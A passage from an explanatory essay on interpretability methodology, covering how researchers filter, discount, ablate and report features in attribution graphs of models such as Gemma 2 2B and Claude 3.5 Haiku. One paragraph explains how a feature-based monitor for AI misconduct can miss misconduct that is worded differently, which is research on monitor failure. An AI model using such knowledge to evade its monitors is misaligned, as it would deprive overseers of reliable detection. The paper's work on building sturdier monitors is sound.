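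That person usually relies on labels. Lin reports that an older labelling method described a feature in layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B as a mix of locations, political words and code, while a newer method called it "cities". The Dallas diagram by Hanna and colleagues includes what appears to be the same feature, in a group for capital cities. Someone who saw only the older label might have discarded the feature.

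The tools are getting better at capturing attention. Hanna and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that their graphs often miss features relevant to attention. In 2026, Neuronpedia added graphs from the OpenMOSS project that include attention features and trace why heads attend where they do.

Neuronpedia also lets users steer whole groups of features. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, suppressed the "Texas" group in the Dallas graph, and the model answered "Albany", the capital of New York. Suppressing the "capital" group made it answer "Texas". Lin calls this strong evidence for the diagram but not proof. A researcher could use the same controls to suppress the features the diagram leaves out.

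### The arguments for each response

The practical argument for removing low-level features is that nobody has time to explain everything in a graph, which often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after pruning. Another argument is that these features can be irrelevant to the question. Someone who asks how a model knows the capital of Texas doesn't need to hear that the prompt was in English.

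The best argument against removing features by label is that researchers often don't know in advance which ones are relevant. Anyone who already believed that the horse classifier recognized horses would have removed the source tag as irrelevant. It is usually safer to rank features by their effect on what the researcher is studying, which doesn't require judging their labels first. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* does this by tracing what raised the output of a probe for a concept, such as toxicity, instead of what made the next token likely.

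Discounting rests on the idea that a good explanation identifies what made the difference. A fire investigator blames the faulty wiring and not the oxygen in the room, although the fire needed both. Ameisen and colleagues similarly suggest leaving features out of their diagrams when those features are present on every prompt in a related family.

But the choice of prompt family can hide a real cause. Gemma 2 2B continued a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan in Spanish. When Hanna and colleagues suppressed a group of features for Spanish and other non-English text, it continued in English. If every prompt in the family were in Spanish, these features would probably be present throughout, and the rule would discount them even though they caused the model to answer in Spanish. Because the result depends on the comparison, a researcher who uses discounting has to say what the comparison was.

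Full reporting has the simplest justification, which is that readers can't judge a choice they can't see. If a paper shows only six features about refunds, readers can't tell how many others the researcher removed. The reply is that a long list can be nearly as uninformative as a short one, because few readers will work through 1,000 features with unreliable labels. Even a raw ranking also depends on choices such as the baseline.

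A full list of active features can also omit the cause. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and answerable questions suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher must know why the "can't answer" features were off, but by default the graph includes only features that were on. In another case, the model refused a malware request that was written in scrambled text. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so even the complete graph could not show where the refusal came from.

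These objections justify not using the raw list as the explanation, but they don't justify withholding it. A researcher can explain the behaviour with a list that discounts low-level features and publish the raw list beside it with little extra work. Removing those features without publishing the raw list is the hardest choice to defend, because it saves the reader no more time than removing them and publishing it.

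### Debugging, monitoring and general claims

Someone debugging a model wants to change its behaviour, so they need to know whether intervening on a feature works. Low-level features are worth testing because they may themselves be the fault, as they largely were in the test with professors and nurses. A ranking that discounts these features is a sensible place to start, but removing them before testing could discard the easiest repair. If a robot reaches for the wrong place, features for position should be among the first to test.

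Monitoring is different because the feature has to work on new text without raising too many false alarms. If any activity triggers an alarm, a feature active on 12 percent of tokens will raise about 120 alarms in a 1,000-token conversation. A density cut-off is therefore reasonable, although the strength of an always-active feature could still be informative.

Rare low-level features can be a greater risk in a monitor because they may look excellent in testing. A feature that detects a phrase common in the test examples of misconduct will miss misconduct that is worded differently. As with the backtracking features described earlier, the researcher should test such a feature on rewritten text before relying on it.

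General claims about how a model works need the most complete account of its computation. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call the published cases a biased sample. They describe their diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". They found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they examined, which could mean the model does not always plan or the transcoder missed some plans.

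These results support the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme, because interventions on the planned words changed how its lines ended. They don't show how often it plans or how much of its writing depends on planning. To establish that, researchers would need to use prompts that weren't selected for their interesting graphs and measure the share of each computation that the named features explain. A comparison with random networks would also help rule out patterns that training did not create.

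If the standard for counting a feature as understood depends on what people expect to be relevant, as it did for CoinRun's raters, models can seem easier to understand simply because they have come to match those expectations.

### What to report with a ranking

Researchers should first state which filter they used and when they settled on it. Someone who tries a density cut-off, a label filter and two comparisons can choose whichever produces the best story. Lindsey and colleagues partly guarded against this by choosing their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions. Researchers could also decide which features to leave out before taking those measurements.

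Any figure for the share of attribution removed needs to state the total it is measured against. In the refund example, the 14 low-level features account for 70 percent of the attribution in the top 20 but only 28 percent of the full total, which includes the weak features and the reconstruction error. Reporting only the 70 percent would exaggerate the importance of these features, just as reporting only the deadline features' 53 percent of the filtered list would exaggerate the importance of the deadline.

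Ablating the removed features as a group tests whether the explanation could safely leave them out. If the chatbot then answers "Yes", the filtered explanation omitted something the decision depended on. The researcher should replace the features' values with those from a similar prompt, because setting every position feature to zero might damage the model's answers to all questions. Weak features should also be ablated as a group, since ablating them one at a time could show almost nothing.

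The unexplained remainder should include whatever the researcher removed. Under the rule in the joint review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors, when a feature is pruned from a graph, its contribution goes to the error node at the same layer and token. *DifFRACT* also moves the effects of untraced features into separate error nodes, except for very small effects. Doing the same for a hand-made diagram would show how much of the graph the diagram leaves unexplained.

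| What to state | Refund example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The filter and when the researcher fixed it | Labels for position, punctuation and exact words, chosen before scoring | Extends the published practice of Lindsey and colleagues from groups to filters |
| Share of attribution removed | 70% of the top 20, 28% of the total | Published for automatic pruning; Ameisen and colleagues propose measuring the loss from hand selection |
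| Effect of ablating the removed group | Whether "No" changes to "Yes" | Inference from the test with professors and nurses |
| Unexplained remainder | 20% from reconstruction error, plus everything removed | Published scoring rule for pruned graphs; using it for hand-made diagrams is an inference |
| Raw list | All 2,020 features, with scores, labels and activation densities | Extends the published practice of sharing interactive graphs |

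Anthropic's interactive graphs show more than the simplified diagrams, but Lindsey and colleagues stress that these graphs are simplifications too. A raw list should therefore be made before pruning and include the baseline and the method of combining tokens. Another researcher could then apply a different filter and see whether the main finding changes.
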